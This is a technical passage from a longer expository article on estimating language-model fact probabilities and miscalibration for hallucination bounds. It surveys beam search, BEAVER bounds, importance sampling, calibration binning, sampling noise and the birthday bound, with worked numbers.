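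Because these percentages refer to the logarithm of the probability, a small gap can add up over a long text. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap averaged 0.005 bits per character. At that rate, the true probability of the 39-character sentence "Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867" would be about 14% higher than the probability of its default split. For a text of 1,000 characters, it would be 32 times as high.

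The average also hides differences between words. Chirkova and colleagues found that 90% of the words and word parts in the Wikipedia text had a default split with more than 99.9% of the probability, and that the exceptions tended to be long or rare. In an extreme case reported by Geh and colleagues, the default split of "Hypnopaturist", Hyp/nop/atu/rist, had only 0.04% of the probability, while Hyp/no/patu/rist had 99.5%. Facts that appear only once in the training data may often concern people with unusual names, so a careful measurement would include a separate check of how those names are split. For ordinary short strings, the default split is a good approximation.

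### What other wordings add

Ignoring other wordings is much riskier than ignoring other splits. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied how readily models reproduce text from their training data. They prompted a model with 50 tokens from a book or article and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50, either exactly or with at most five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced.

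For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters gave the exact continuation a probability of 0.143. Choosing the most likely token at each step produced a slightly different text, with a probability of 0.148. Counting all the near-identical continuations that a search found raised the total to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

In other passages, the exact text accounted for almost none of the probability. With the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages from the novel were below the 0.001 threshold when only the exact wording counted, but above it when small variations were included. In 1,289 of these, the exact wording had a probability of zero, which was possible because Cooper and colleagues let the model choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step. In one case, a continuation that differed from the exact text only in the spacing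 around a dash had a probability of 0.777.

These totals are still not probabilities of facts. Changing "7 November" to "8 November" is a small edit that produces a different factoid, while "Curie's birthday is 7 November" expresses the same factoid but may be too many edits away from the original to count. Cooper and colleagues also chose text that models might have memorised, which should favour the exact wording. When a model states a fact without reproducing memorised text, any one sentence may account for an even smaller share of the total.

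### What sampling costs

The obvious alternative to adding up wordings is to let the model write many texts and count how many state the fact. This avoids the need for a list of wordings, and the estimate is correct on average. If the fact has probability $g$ and the model writes $N$ texts, the estimate has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-g)/(Ng)}$. For a relative error of 10%, we need

$$N=\frac{100\,(1-g)}{g}.$$

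| Probability of the fact | Texts needed to see it at least once, with 95% confidence | Texts needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | about 230 |
| 0.01 | about 300 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 100,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 100 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | 100 billion |

Measuring the probability of a very common fact therefore takes relatively few texts. But the hypothetical spreading model gave each of its 300,000 seen facts a probability of only about 2.7 in a million, and estimating one of those probabilities to within 10% takes about 37.5 million texts. The same texts can be used for all 300,000 facts, so each fact doesn't need its own sample. However, the collapsing function must process every text, which takes a lot of computation if it relies on another language model.

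The spreading model gave each unseen factoid a probability of 2 in ten trillion, so measuring one to the same accuracy would take 500 trillion texts. With any practical number of samples, nearly all the unseen factoids, including the true ones, would have an estimate of exactly zero. These zero estimates are a problem because measuring miscalibration depends on putting each fact in the right bin.

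A prompt can make a fact much easier to sample. After "Marie Curie was born on", a model may give the correct date a probability of 0.9, even if it hardly ever mentions Curie without a prompt. This probability is conditional on the prompt, so to recover $g(y)$, a measurer would have to multiply it by the probability that the model writes that beginning by itself, then do the same for every other context in which the model might state the fact. Results for one prompt also aren't a safe guide to results for others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking rewrites of a question could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

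### Adding up the wordings one can find

One partial remedy is to list as many wordings as possible, compute the exact probability of each and add them up. The total is a lower bound on $g(y)$ because including the omitted texts could not reduce it, provided that no text is counted twice. If the list contains both "Curie was born on 7 November" and "Curie was born on 7 November 1867" as beginnings of texts, the probability of the first already includes the probability of the second.

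A program can search for likely wordings. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search, which builds many continuations at once and keeps only the most probable ones. At each step, their program extends each of 20 partial texts with each of its 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the best 20 results. At the last step, it keeps all 800 candidates and adds up the probabilities of those that match the target. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage with a probability of around 0.01, the search recovered 89% of the value they estimated from 10,000 samples, while 20 ordinary samples contained no match.

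Beam search works well here because most tokens in a memorised text are the ones the model ranks first. If a 50-token text has a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.87. Cooper and colleagues show that such a text can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine of the 50 steps. But a fact with many possible wordings may have a high total probability even if each wording is too unlikely to remain among the 20 candidates the search keeps.

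### Bounds from both sides

$g(y)$ could be much larger than a lower bound. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also gives an upper bound. The method treats the model's possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. It always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and it classifies each finished answer with a fixed test. For a fact, the test would check whether the answer states that fact.

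At any point in the search, the total probability of the finished answers that pass the test is a lower bound on the fact's probability. Adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives an upper bound. Suppose the search has found answers with a total probability of 0.5 that state the fact and 0.3 that don't. The fact's probability is between 0.5 and 0.7, and further searching can only narrow this range. Unlike a confidence interval, the range is certain to contain the true value, as long as the test classifies answers correctly.

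Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. Answers were limited to 16 tokens for the email test and 32 for the other two. The average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer were 0.022 and 0.237 for Llama 3.3, and 0.684 and 0.908 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Each of the five models had an average gap between 0.21 and 0.39. A baseline that added up the exact probabilities of sampled answers left far wider gaps for most of the models, with bounds of 0.011 and 0.972 for Llama 3.3. BEAVER classified 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as risky as the baseline did, with fewer than a quarter as many passes of the model.

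A gap of 0.2 is acceptable for checking whether a model usually answers a prompt correctly. For a fact with a probability of one in a million, it leaves a useless upper bound of at least 0.2. A better search order wouldn't help, because Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one answer per pass can resolve every sequence above a chosen probability in fewer passes. Almost 1,000 beginnings of a given length can each have a probability above 0.001, and almost a million can each have a probability above one in a million. For answers of 20 tokens, the lower threshold could therefore require up to about 20 million passes. Even then, the fact's probability might be spread over wordings that are each below the threshold.

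Other searches look for rare outputs directly and compute only a lower bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compare the model's internal activations on examples of harmful and harmless answers to a prompt, and use the difference to direct the search towards branches that are likely to be harmful. A bad guess slows the search but never makes the bound wrong, because the bound is the sum of the exact probabilities of the harmful answers found. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answer.

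This method would need some changes to work for facts. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so the program can stop there and count the whole branch. But an answer can state a fact and withdraw it in the next sentence, so the program would have to follow each branch to the end or accept some errors. The method would also need a separate set of examples for each fact. Wadhwa and colleagues built a faster version, but it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did with the same budget per prompt.

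### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling can also make a rare fact appear more often. A measurer draws texts from an altered model that states the fact frequently, then weights each text that states it by the text's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model states a fact once in 10,000 texts and the altered model once in ten. In the ideal case, every text that states the fact gets the same weight, 0.001. A sample of 500 texts then contains about 50 that state the fact and gives an estimate with a relative error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need more than half a million texts for the same accuracy.

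Angell and colleagues applied this idea to harmful answers. They made each model more willing to answer harmful questions by adding a vector to its internal activations. To keep the altered model close to the original, they mixed the two models' predictions or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. On a set of 313 harmful questions, this method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Estimating rates of hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) took about 5% of the usual number of samples.

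Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which gives only a rough comparison for low-probability answers. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only once, on average, in that many samples, and the facts that matter for the hallucination bound can be hundreds or thousands of times rarer.

The altered model also has to use the same wordings as the original. If the original usually gives a birthday in brackets after the person's name, but the altered model nearly always writes a full sentence, most samples will miss the bracketed version and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally the bracketed version will appear with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high. These errors cancel out on average, but a measurer with only one sample can't average them.

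Angell and colleagues could use one altered model for all their questions because harmful answers share a feature that can be targeted with a single vector. Separate facts about 300,000 people probably don't share such a feature. One could instead give the model each fact, ask for texts that mention it, and weight each text by its probability without the prompt. This would require a new sample for each fact, whereas one large ordinary sample covers them all.

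### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave very small transformers random strings as input and estimated how often a particular token would have the highest probability of coming next. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, while each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

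They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare token. Activation extrapolation uses ordinary inputs to learn how the model's internal activations vary, then estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the token. The better version of activation extrapolation divides each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 observations into about 4 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

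That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero. They adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a measurer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a scoring rule that doesn't need this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to give estimates that are too high, because it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't.

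Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for example, can be split into nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a safety test, the recombination method could do better. There is no such reason to prefer high estimates when measuring calibration, because an error in either direction can put a fact in the wrong bin.

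Both studies concern single tokens in models with at most four layers, but their problem has the same form as the calculation of $g(y)$. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model can define a complicated event by answering a question about the first model's output. If the model under study writes the random input texts, and a second model answers "yes" or "no" to whether each text states the fact, then the probability of "yes" is exactly $g(y)$. Their experiments don't cover this case, because the input tokens are independent, while the words of a real text depend on one another. As a next step, they suggest adapting some of the methods to inputs written by a language model.

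## Estimating miscalibration from samples

Even if a program could compute $g(y)$ exactly for any factoid, measuring the miscalibration would require samples from $p$, the distribution of facts in real text.

Using a separate bin for each value of $g$ doesn't help much here. A real model hardly ever gives two factoids exactly the same probability, so almost every bin would contain a single factoid. Averaging $p$ within such a bin changes nothing, so miscalibration becomes the total variation distance between $g$ and $p$. Comparing samples item by item can't estimate that distance. Two samples of 10,000 factoids from the same uniform distribution over a trillion would almost certainly have no factoid in common, so they would look completely different.

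The exact definition of miscalibration is also sensitive to tiny changes in a model's probabilities. The spreading model, which divided 0.20 of its probability equally among a trillion unseen factoids, had a miscalibration of at most about 0.007. If we change each of its probabilities by less than one part in a million, so that no two are equal, its output stays practically the same but its miscalibration rises to about 0.20 or more. This happens because real text puts about 0.20 of its probability on a million unseen truths, and the model gives those truths almost none. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, make the same criticism of the usual calibration error for classifiers, which small changes to the classifier can change a lot.

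### Two binning rules

Kalai and Vempala therefore also define bins that group factoids with similar probabilities. They give two rules for drawing them.

Under the equal-mass rule, we sort all factoids by $g$ and cut the list so that each of $b$ bins holds about $1/b$ of the model's output. With 200 bins, each holds about 0.5%. No bin is short of generated facts, but the bins can span very wide ranges of probability. The lowest one runs from zero up to whatever probability is needed to fill it.

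The equal-width rule makes bins equally wide in log-probability by placing their edges at powers of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each bin's lower edge is 10% below its upper edge, so the first bin covers probabilities from 0.9 to 1, the next from 0.81 to 0.9, and so on. About 200 bins reach down to one in a billion, and a separate bin holds factoids whose probability is exactly zero. Bins of equal width in ordinary probability would be useless for facts, because ten of them would put every factoid with probability below 0.1 into the same bin.

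Miao and Kearns used the equal-width rule with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and report that equal-mass bins gave indistinguishable results in their experiments.

Under both rules, miscalibration compares each $g(y)$ with the bin's average, $p(B)/|B|$. When $g$ varies within the bin, the comparison requires knowing $|B|$, the number of factoids in the bin. In the lowest bins nearly all the factoids are false, and nobody has a list of the false statements that a model gives a probability of about 2 in ten trillion.

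The number of factoids in a bin can greatly affect miscalibration. Suppose we use ten equal-mass bins, and the lowest holds 10% of the model's output and 10% of real text. If it contains a billion factoids with equal $g$, it contributes nothing to miscalibration. But suppose it also contains a trillion factoids with zero probability under the model, perhaps because the software samples only from the most likely tokens. Averaging then assigns nearly all of that 10% of real text to factoids the model never generates, and the bin contributes almost 0.10. We could not detect those trillion factoids by sampling the model's output.

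### Removing the count

The equal-width rule offers a way out. Kalai and Vempala define the generative calibration error as

$$\mathrm{GCE}_\varepsilon(g,p)=\frac12\sum_B\bigl|p(B)-g(B)\bigr|,$$

where the sum runs over the equal-width bins. It depends only on the share of real text and the share of the model's output in each bin. Their Lemma 7 relates it to $\mathrm{Mis}_\varepsilon$, the full miscalibration with the same bins:

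$$\mathrm{Mis}_\varepsilon(g,p)-\varepsilon\;\le\;\mathrm{GCE}_\varepsilon(g,p)\;\le\;\mathrm{Mis}_\varepsilon(g,p).$$

The generative calibration error is the distance between $p$ and $g$ after averaging both within bins, whereas miscalibration averages only $p$. The model probabilities in a bin are all within about 10% of one another, so averaging $g$ as well changes little. For example, factoids with model probabilities of 0.097 and 0.089 share a bin when $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the pair's total probability in real text is also 0.186, the bin adds nothing to the generative calibration error. It adds 0.004 to miscalibration, because the average of 0.093 differs from each model probability by 0.004.

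The allowance of $\varepsilon$ is larger than necessary. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, averaging moves at most about 2.6% of a bin's probability mass, which happens when the bin's factoids are split about evenly between its two edges. The lemma would therefore still hold with an allowance of 0.026 instead of 0.1.

In the hallucination bound, $\mathrm{GCE}_\varepsilon(g,p)+\varepsilon$ can therefore take the place of miscalibration, and the other terms stay the same. The number of factoids in each bin has dropped out. What remains is a comparison of two histograms:

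1. Fix the kind of fact, the collapsing function and $\varepsilon$ before looking at any results.
2. Draw documents from the same source as the training data, but not from the training data themselves, and reduce each to its factoid.
3. Let the model write texts without a prompt, and reduce those to factoids in the same way.
4. Compute $g(y)$ for every factoid in both samples.
5. Put each factoid in bin number $\lfloor \ln g(y)/\ln(1-\varepsilon)\rfloor$, or in the zero bin if $g(y)=0$. A factoid that occurs several times in a sample counts each time.
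6. Work out what share of each sample falls in each bin.
7. Add up the absolute differences between the shares and halve the total.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the spreading model's seen facts all go into bin 121 and its unseen factoids into bin 277. Of 10,000 facts from real text, about 8,000 would land in bin 121 and 2,000 in bin 277, and the model's own output would split the same way, so the estimated miscalibration is close to zero. The repeating model only reproduces training examples. About 2,000 of the real facts would land in its zero bin, but none of its generated facts would, so the estimate is about 0.20 or more.

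### Facts in the wrong bin

A measurer usually has only an estimate of $g(y)$, and the bins are narrow. If the estimates have a standard error of 10%, about three in five facts land in the wrong bin. To put nine in ten in the right bin, the standard error must fall to about 1.3%, which takes nearly 60 times as many sampled texts.

These small errors have a limited effect if the measurer uses the same estimate for a fact every time it appears. If $g$ equals $p$, the two distributions still assign equal probability to every bin. Kalai and Vempala's proof also holds for any set of bins that doesn't depend on $p$. But the bins now mix probabilities that differ by more than 10%, so an allowance of $\varepsilon$ may no longer be enough.

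Estimating $g$ from the same generated texts that go into the histogram is much worse. Suppose the spreading model writes 10,000 texts, and we estimate each fact's probability by how often it occurs among them. Every generated fact gets an estimate of at least one in 10,000. About 98% of the facts from real text don't occur in the model's sample, so their estimates are zero. The histograms barely overlap, so a model with almost no miscalibration appears to have a miscalibration of about 0.98.

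Estimating $g$ from a separate set of generated texts removes this bias but hides most of the true miscalibration, because about 98% of the facts in both samples now fall in the zero bin. The repeating model would seem well calibrated too. If each of its repeated facts occurs eight times in the training data, its estimated miscalibration would be at most about 0.06, apart from noise, although its true miscalibration is at least about 0.20.

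Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, faced a milder form of this problem. They extended the hallucination bound to scientific discoveries and trained models to propose chemical formulas for new materials. They estimated each formula's probability from 16 answers to the same prompt, then computed an ordinary calibration error with ten equal-width bins. With 16 answers, the smallest nonzero estimate was 0.0625. Such estimates can show whether calibration changes much between training runs, which was their purpose, but they can't distinguish a formula with a probability of one in a thousand from a formula with a probability of one in a million.

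### Sampling noise

Even with exact values of $g$, the two histograms differ by chance. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and each of 200 bins holds 0.5% of both distributions. If we draw $N=10{,}000$ facts from each distribution, we expect every bin to contain 50 facts from each sample.

The share of one sample that falls in a given bin has a variance of about $1/(bN)$, where $b$ is the number of bins. The difference between the two shares has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(bN)}$, or 0.001. For a roughly normal quantity centred on zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Adding this up over all the bins and halving gives

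$$\frac{b}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{bN}}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{\pi N}}=\sqrt{\frac{200}{10{,}000\,\pi}}\approx 0.08.$$

The perfectly calibrated model therefore appears to have a miscalibration of about 0.08. Repeating the measurement and averaging doesn't help, since nearly every repetition would give a value between 0.07 and 0.09. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but slowly, to 0.008 with a million facts from each distribution. The noise is greatest when bins are equally filled, and real equal-width bins would usually be filled less evenly and produce somewhat less.

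Narrower bins reduce the allowance $\varepsilon$ but increase the noise. The table assumes 10,000 facts from each distribution and equally filled bins that reach down to a probability of one in a billion.

| Bin width $\varepsilon$ | Number of bins | Noise | Noise plus $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,060 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | about 400 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | about 200 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
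| 0.2 | about 90 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | about 30 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

For a monofact rate of 0.20 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the floor on a perfectly calibrated model's hallucination rate would be only 0.02, even before we subtract the sparsity and sampling terms. Noise of this kind raises the measured miscalibration, which lowers the floor, so a real violation of the theorem could go unnoticed.

Miao and Kearns include a penalty for sampling error in their own version of the bound, $\sqrt{(b\ln 2+\ln(2/\eta))/(2n)}$. For 200 bins, 100,000 facts and 99% confidence, the penalty is about 0.027. It covers sampling error in the real text but not in the model's output, because their version assumes the model's share of each bin is known.

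Statisticians know the problem from the expected calibration error of classifiers, which compares their confidence with their accuracy. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that binned estimates are never negative, so chance deviations make a perfectly calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. The same study found that the bias shrinks as the true error grows. Subtracting 0.08 from every result would therefore overcorrect the estimate for a miscalibrated model.

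Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed a better correction from weather forecasting, which estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. Because errors in different bins partly cancel, the number of samples needed with this correction grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins. Their proof covers squared differences, but the hallucination bound uses absolute ones. Their correction for absolute differences worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

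Another option is to split the data. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that to estimate an absolute difference, an estimator only has to learn whether the true frequency is above or below the model's probability, and can then measure the gap on fresh data. For the histograms, this means using half of each sample to find the bins where real text seems to have the larger share, then using the other half to subtract the model's total share in those bins from real text's. For a perfectly calibrated model, the result is zero on average, and its standard error is at most about 0.01 with 5,000 facts from each distribution in the second half.

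The split estimate is too low on average when noise makes it hard to tell which share is larger. If a true error of 0.08 were spread evenly over 200 bins, the first half of the data would correctly identify the larger share in only about 71% of them, and the average estimate would be 0.034. The plain histogram estimate is too high on average, so reporting both gives a useful range.

### What wide bins hide

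Wide bins can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues prove that grouping a classifier's outputs into bins never raises its calibration error. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the estimated error of one classifier of ImageNet photographs was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that an estimate can be too high or too low, since noise tends to raise it while binning lowers it.

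Lemma 7 does not rule this out, because it compares two quantities that use the same bins. In the earlier example, suppose real text puts all of its 0.186 probability on the factoid with model probability 0.097 and none on the one with 0.089. The generative calibration error is still zero, and full miscalibration with these bins is still 0.004. If each exact probability had its own bin, the pair would contribute 0.089.

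Hidden errors are less of a problem when testing the hallucination bound, which stays valid despite them because it holds for any choice of $\varepsilon$. The main drawback of wide bins here is the allowance that comes with them.

### Very many classes

Calibration is much harder to test for classifiers with many classes. Gopalan and colleagues consider a classifier that gives each input a probability for each of $k$ classes. The classifier is fully calibrated if, among all inputs with the same list of probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies. Any test that reliably distinguishes a fully calibrated classifier from one at distance $\alpha$ or more from calibration needs at least $(c/\alpha)^{(k-1)/2}$ samples, for some constant $c$ and large enough $k$. For small $\alpha$, this number grows exponentially with the number of classes.

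The cause is the number of possible lists. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, round them in a way that keeps the number of bins down, but 100 classes and steps of 0.1 still allow up to about 47 trillion bins. They show that a manageable number of samples is enough to calibrate a classifier if the error measure gives extra weight to bins with a lot of probability. Their result doesn't cover plain sums of absolute errors, like the one in the hallucination bound.

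Fact-level calibration avoids this exponential growth in samples when the model writes without a prompt. There is then only one distribution over factoids, and the histogram sorts them by a single number, $g(y)$. The noise depends on the number of bins but not on the number of factoids, so adding more falsehoods does not increase it. The number of samples needed would again grow exponentially if we required full calibration over all possible answers across many prompts.

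Miscalibration is also harder to estimate when a predictor must be calibrated within many overlapping groups, such as facts about athletes, about doctors and about people born in Peru. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a method for estimating this error, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of distinct probabilities the predictor uses. The paper also proves that no fast algorithm can approximate the error closely in every case, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

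### Getting samples of real text

A model can write as many texts as the measurer can pay for, but facts from real text are harder to get. If one document in 10,000 states a birthday, collecting 10,000 birthdays takes 100 million documents. With 10,000 real facts, even unlimited text from the model only lowers the noise for 200 bins from 0.08 to about 0.056.

The documents also have to come from the same distribution as the training data, but many developers don't publish their data or explain in detail how they selected it, so an outsider has to use a substitute, such as a public collection of web pages. If the substitute's distribution of facts is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from $p$, the estimate of miscalibration can be wrong by up to 0.1, however large the sample is.

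Filtering is one reason for such a gap. Developers discard pages they consider low quality and may include some sources more than once. Facts from forum posts could then be much rarer in the training data than on the web, and facts from encyclopedias more common. A model that matched its training distribution perfectly would look miscalibrated when compared with unfiltered pages.

Duplicates cause a similar problem. Kalai and Vempala note that developers make significant efforts to remove them. If 1,000 sites carry the same press release, its facts have 1,000 chances to be drawn from the raw web but perhaps only one from the cleaned data. The measurer therefore has to clean the new sample in the same way. But discarding every new document that has a copy in the training data introduces another bias, because it removes facts the model has already seen and makes unseen facts appear more common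 than they are.

Web pages aren't independent draws either. A thousand pages from one sports site may repeat the same few kinds of fact, so they reduce the noise much less than a thousand pages from different sites would.

The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't change. Text written after the training data were collected would be easy to recognise as new, but some of it describes new events. If 5% of the facts in a new sample concern such events, they could add up to 0.05 to the measured miscalibration. New facts can be very different from old ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on a materials database as it stood in November 2024 and tested on formulas that first appeared in its September 2025 version. In a sample of 1,000 test materials, 72.3% combined chemical elements in a way that no training material did. Uzunoglu and colleagues chose the test materials for their novelty,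 so this figure overstates how much the whole database changed. But anyone who measures miscalibration using only new facts would make the same selection.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by setting aside a random selection of pages from the cleaned data before training. Holding out whole websites instead would remove facts that only those sites repeat, so the sample would contain too many unseen facts. Because pages from the same site are so alike, the measurer can estimate the uncertainty better by resampling whole sites than by resampling single pages.

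## Simpler quantities that stand in for miscalibration

Two later papers each replace miscalibration with a quantity that is easier to measure and prove a hallucination bound for it. Kalai and colleagues compare the model with real text at a single probability threshold. Miao and Kearns keep many bins but take real text's share of each bin from the training data, which removes the need to know $p$.

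### Telling valid outputs from errors

Kalai and colleagues start from a different task, deciding whether a given output is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of errors, and assume that real text contains no errors. Assume also that a canonical format allows only one way to write each fact, so every output is one factoid and $g$ and $p$ keep their meanings. Half of the test examples are valid outputs drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E$.

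Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The classifier accepts an output if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong, the hallucination rate satisfies

$$g(E)\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\bigl|g(A)-p(A)\bigr|,$$

where $A$ is the set of outputs above the threshold.

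The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid outputs separately. Each wrongly accepted error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output, so these errors add at least twice as much to the hallucination rate as to the misclassification rate.

Each wrongly rejected valid output $x$ makes up $p(x)/2$ of the test, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the total for these outputs. The model's own share below the threshold can be smaller by at most $\delta$. Valid outputs contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to the model's share, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the model's share consists of errors.

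For example, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The bound on the hallucination rate is then $1-1/364$, or 0.99725, and the true rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

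### One threshold instead of many bins

$\delta$ is miscalibration computed with only two bins, one above the threshold and one below. Merging bins can cancel differences but never create them, so $\delta$ is at most as large as miscalibration with a separate bin for every value of $g$, and it can be much smaller. In the hypothetical world with six factoids, three were false, so the threshold is 1/3. The model's probabilities were all 0.3 or 0.1, all below it, so $\delta$ is zero even in the version where miscalibration was 0.1.

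A small $\delta$ is therefore poor evidence that a model is calibrated. This doesn't matter for the hallucination bound, because the proof needs agreement at only one threshold. The bound subtracts $\delta$, so a smaller $\delta$ gives a higher floor.

Kalai and colleagues remark that "an auditor can trivially estimate" $\delta$. The auditor collects outputs from real text and from the model, computes the model's probability for each, and compares the shares above $1/|E|$. With 10,000 outputs from each source and 80% of them above the threshold, the difference in shares has a standard error of about 0.006. If the true $\delta$ were zero, the estimate would still average about 0.005 because of sampling noise, whereas the same noise produced an apparent miscalibration of about 0.08 with 200 bins. The auditor also doesn't need the allowance $\varepsilon$ for differences within bins or the number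 of factoids in each bin.

### Why training tends to make δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average log-loss. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every output in $A$ by $1+\alpha$ and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The expected log-loss under $p$ changes by

$$\ln\bigl(1+\alpha\,g(A)\bigr)-p(A)\ln(1+\alpha).$$

The slope of this expression at $\alpha=0$ is $g(A)-p(A)$, which has absolute value $\delta$. Unless $\delta$ is zero, a small rescaling in one direction lowers the loss, so the model isn't at a minimum. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, works through the slope calculation.

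As Kalai and colleagues point out, this argument requires a model flexible enough to carry out the rescaling, at least approximately. The gain from rescaling can also be tiny. If $p(A)$ is 0.80 and $g(A)$ is 0.78, then $\delta$ is 0.02, but the best rescaling lowers the loss by only about 0.0012 nats (0.0017 bits) per example. Training might easily leave a gap that small.

As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. The plots support the general argument about pretraining, but they cover questions with only four possible answers and don't measure $\delta$ for text that a model writes freely.

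The derivation uses the expected loss over $p$, but in actual training a developer can only minimise the loss on a finite set of examples. If a model reaches a minimum of that loss, the same calculation shows that $\delta$ is zero on the training examples, but it may still be large on new ones.

### The birthday bound

To turn the classification result into a bound that uses the training data, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen uniformly at random, independently of other answers, and can be written in only one way. They also assume that the response in real text is the correct answer with some probability and otherwise "I don't know", which never counts as an error. The singleton rate, $\widehat{SR}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $n$.

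With probability at least 99%, any model trained on such data satisfies

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{SR}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln n}{\sqrt n}-\delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The threshold is now $1/\min_c|E_c|$, and the classifier compares it with the model's probability for an answer given the question.

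Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20 and $\delta$ is 0.02. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.0055. For a million training examples the bound is

$$0.20-0.0055-0.118-0.02\approx 0.06.$$

| Training examples about birthdays | Sampling term | Lowest possible hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | no floor above zero |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 10 million | 0.04 | 0.13 |
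| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.17 |

Only examples about birthdays count here. At one birthday per 10,000 documents, 100 million examples take a trillion documents.

The bound is still a large improvement for birthdays. The original theorem's sparsity term alone was 0.82 at 99% confidence, because the proof used Markov's inequality, which allows for the worst case. Here the answers are independent, so good and bad luck on different questions mostly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter limit.

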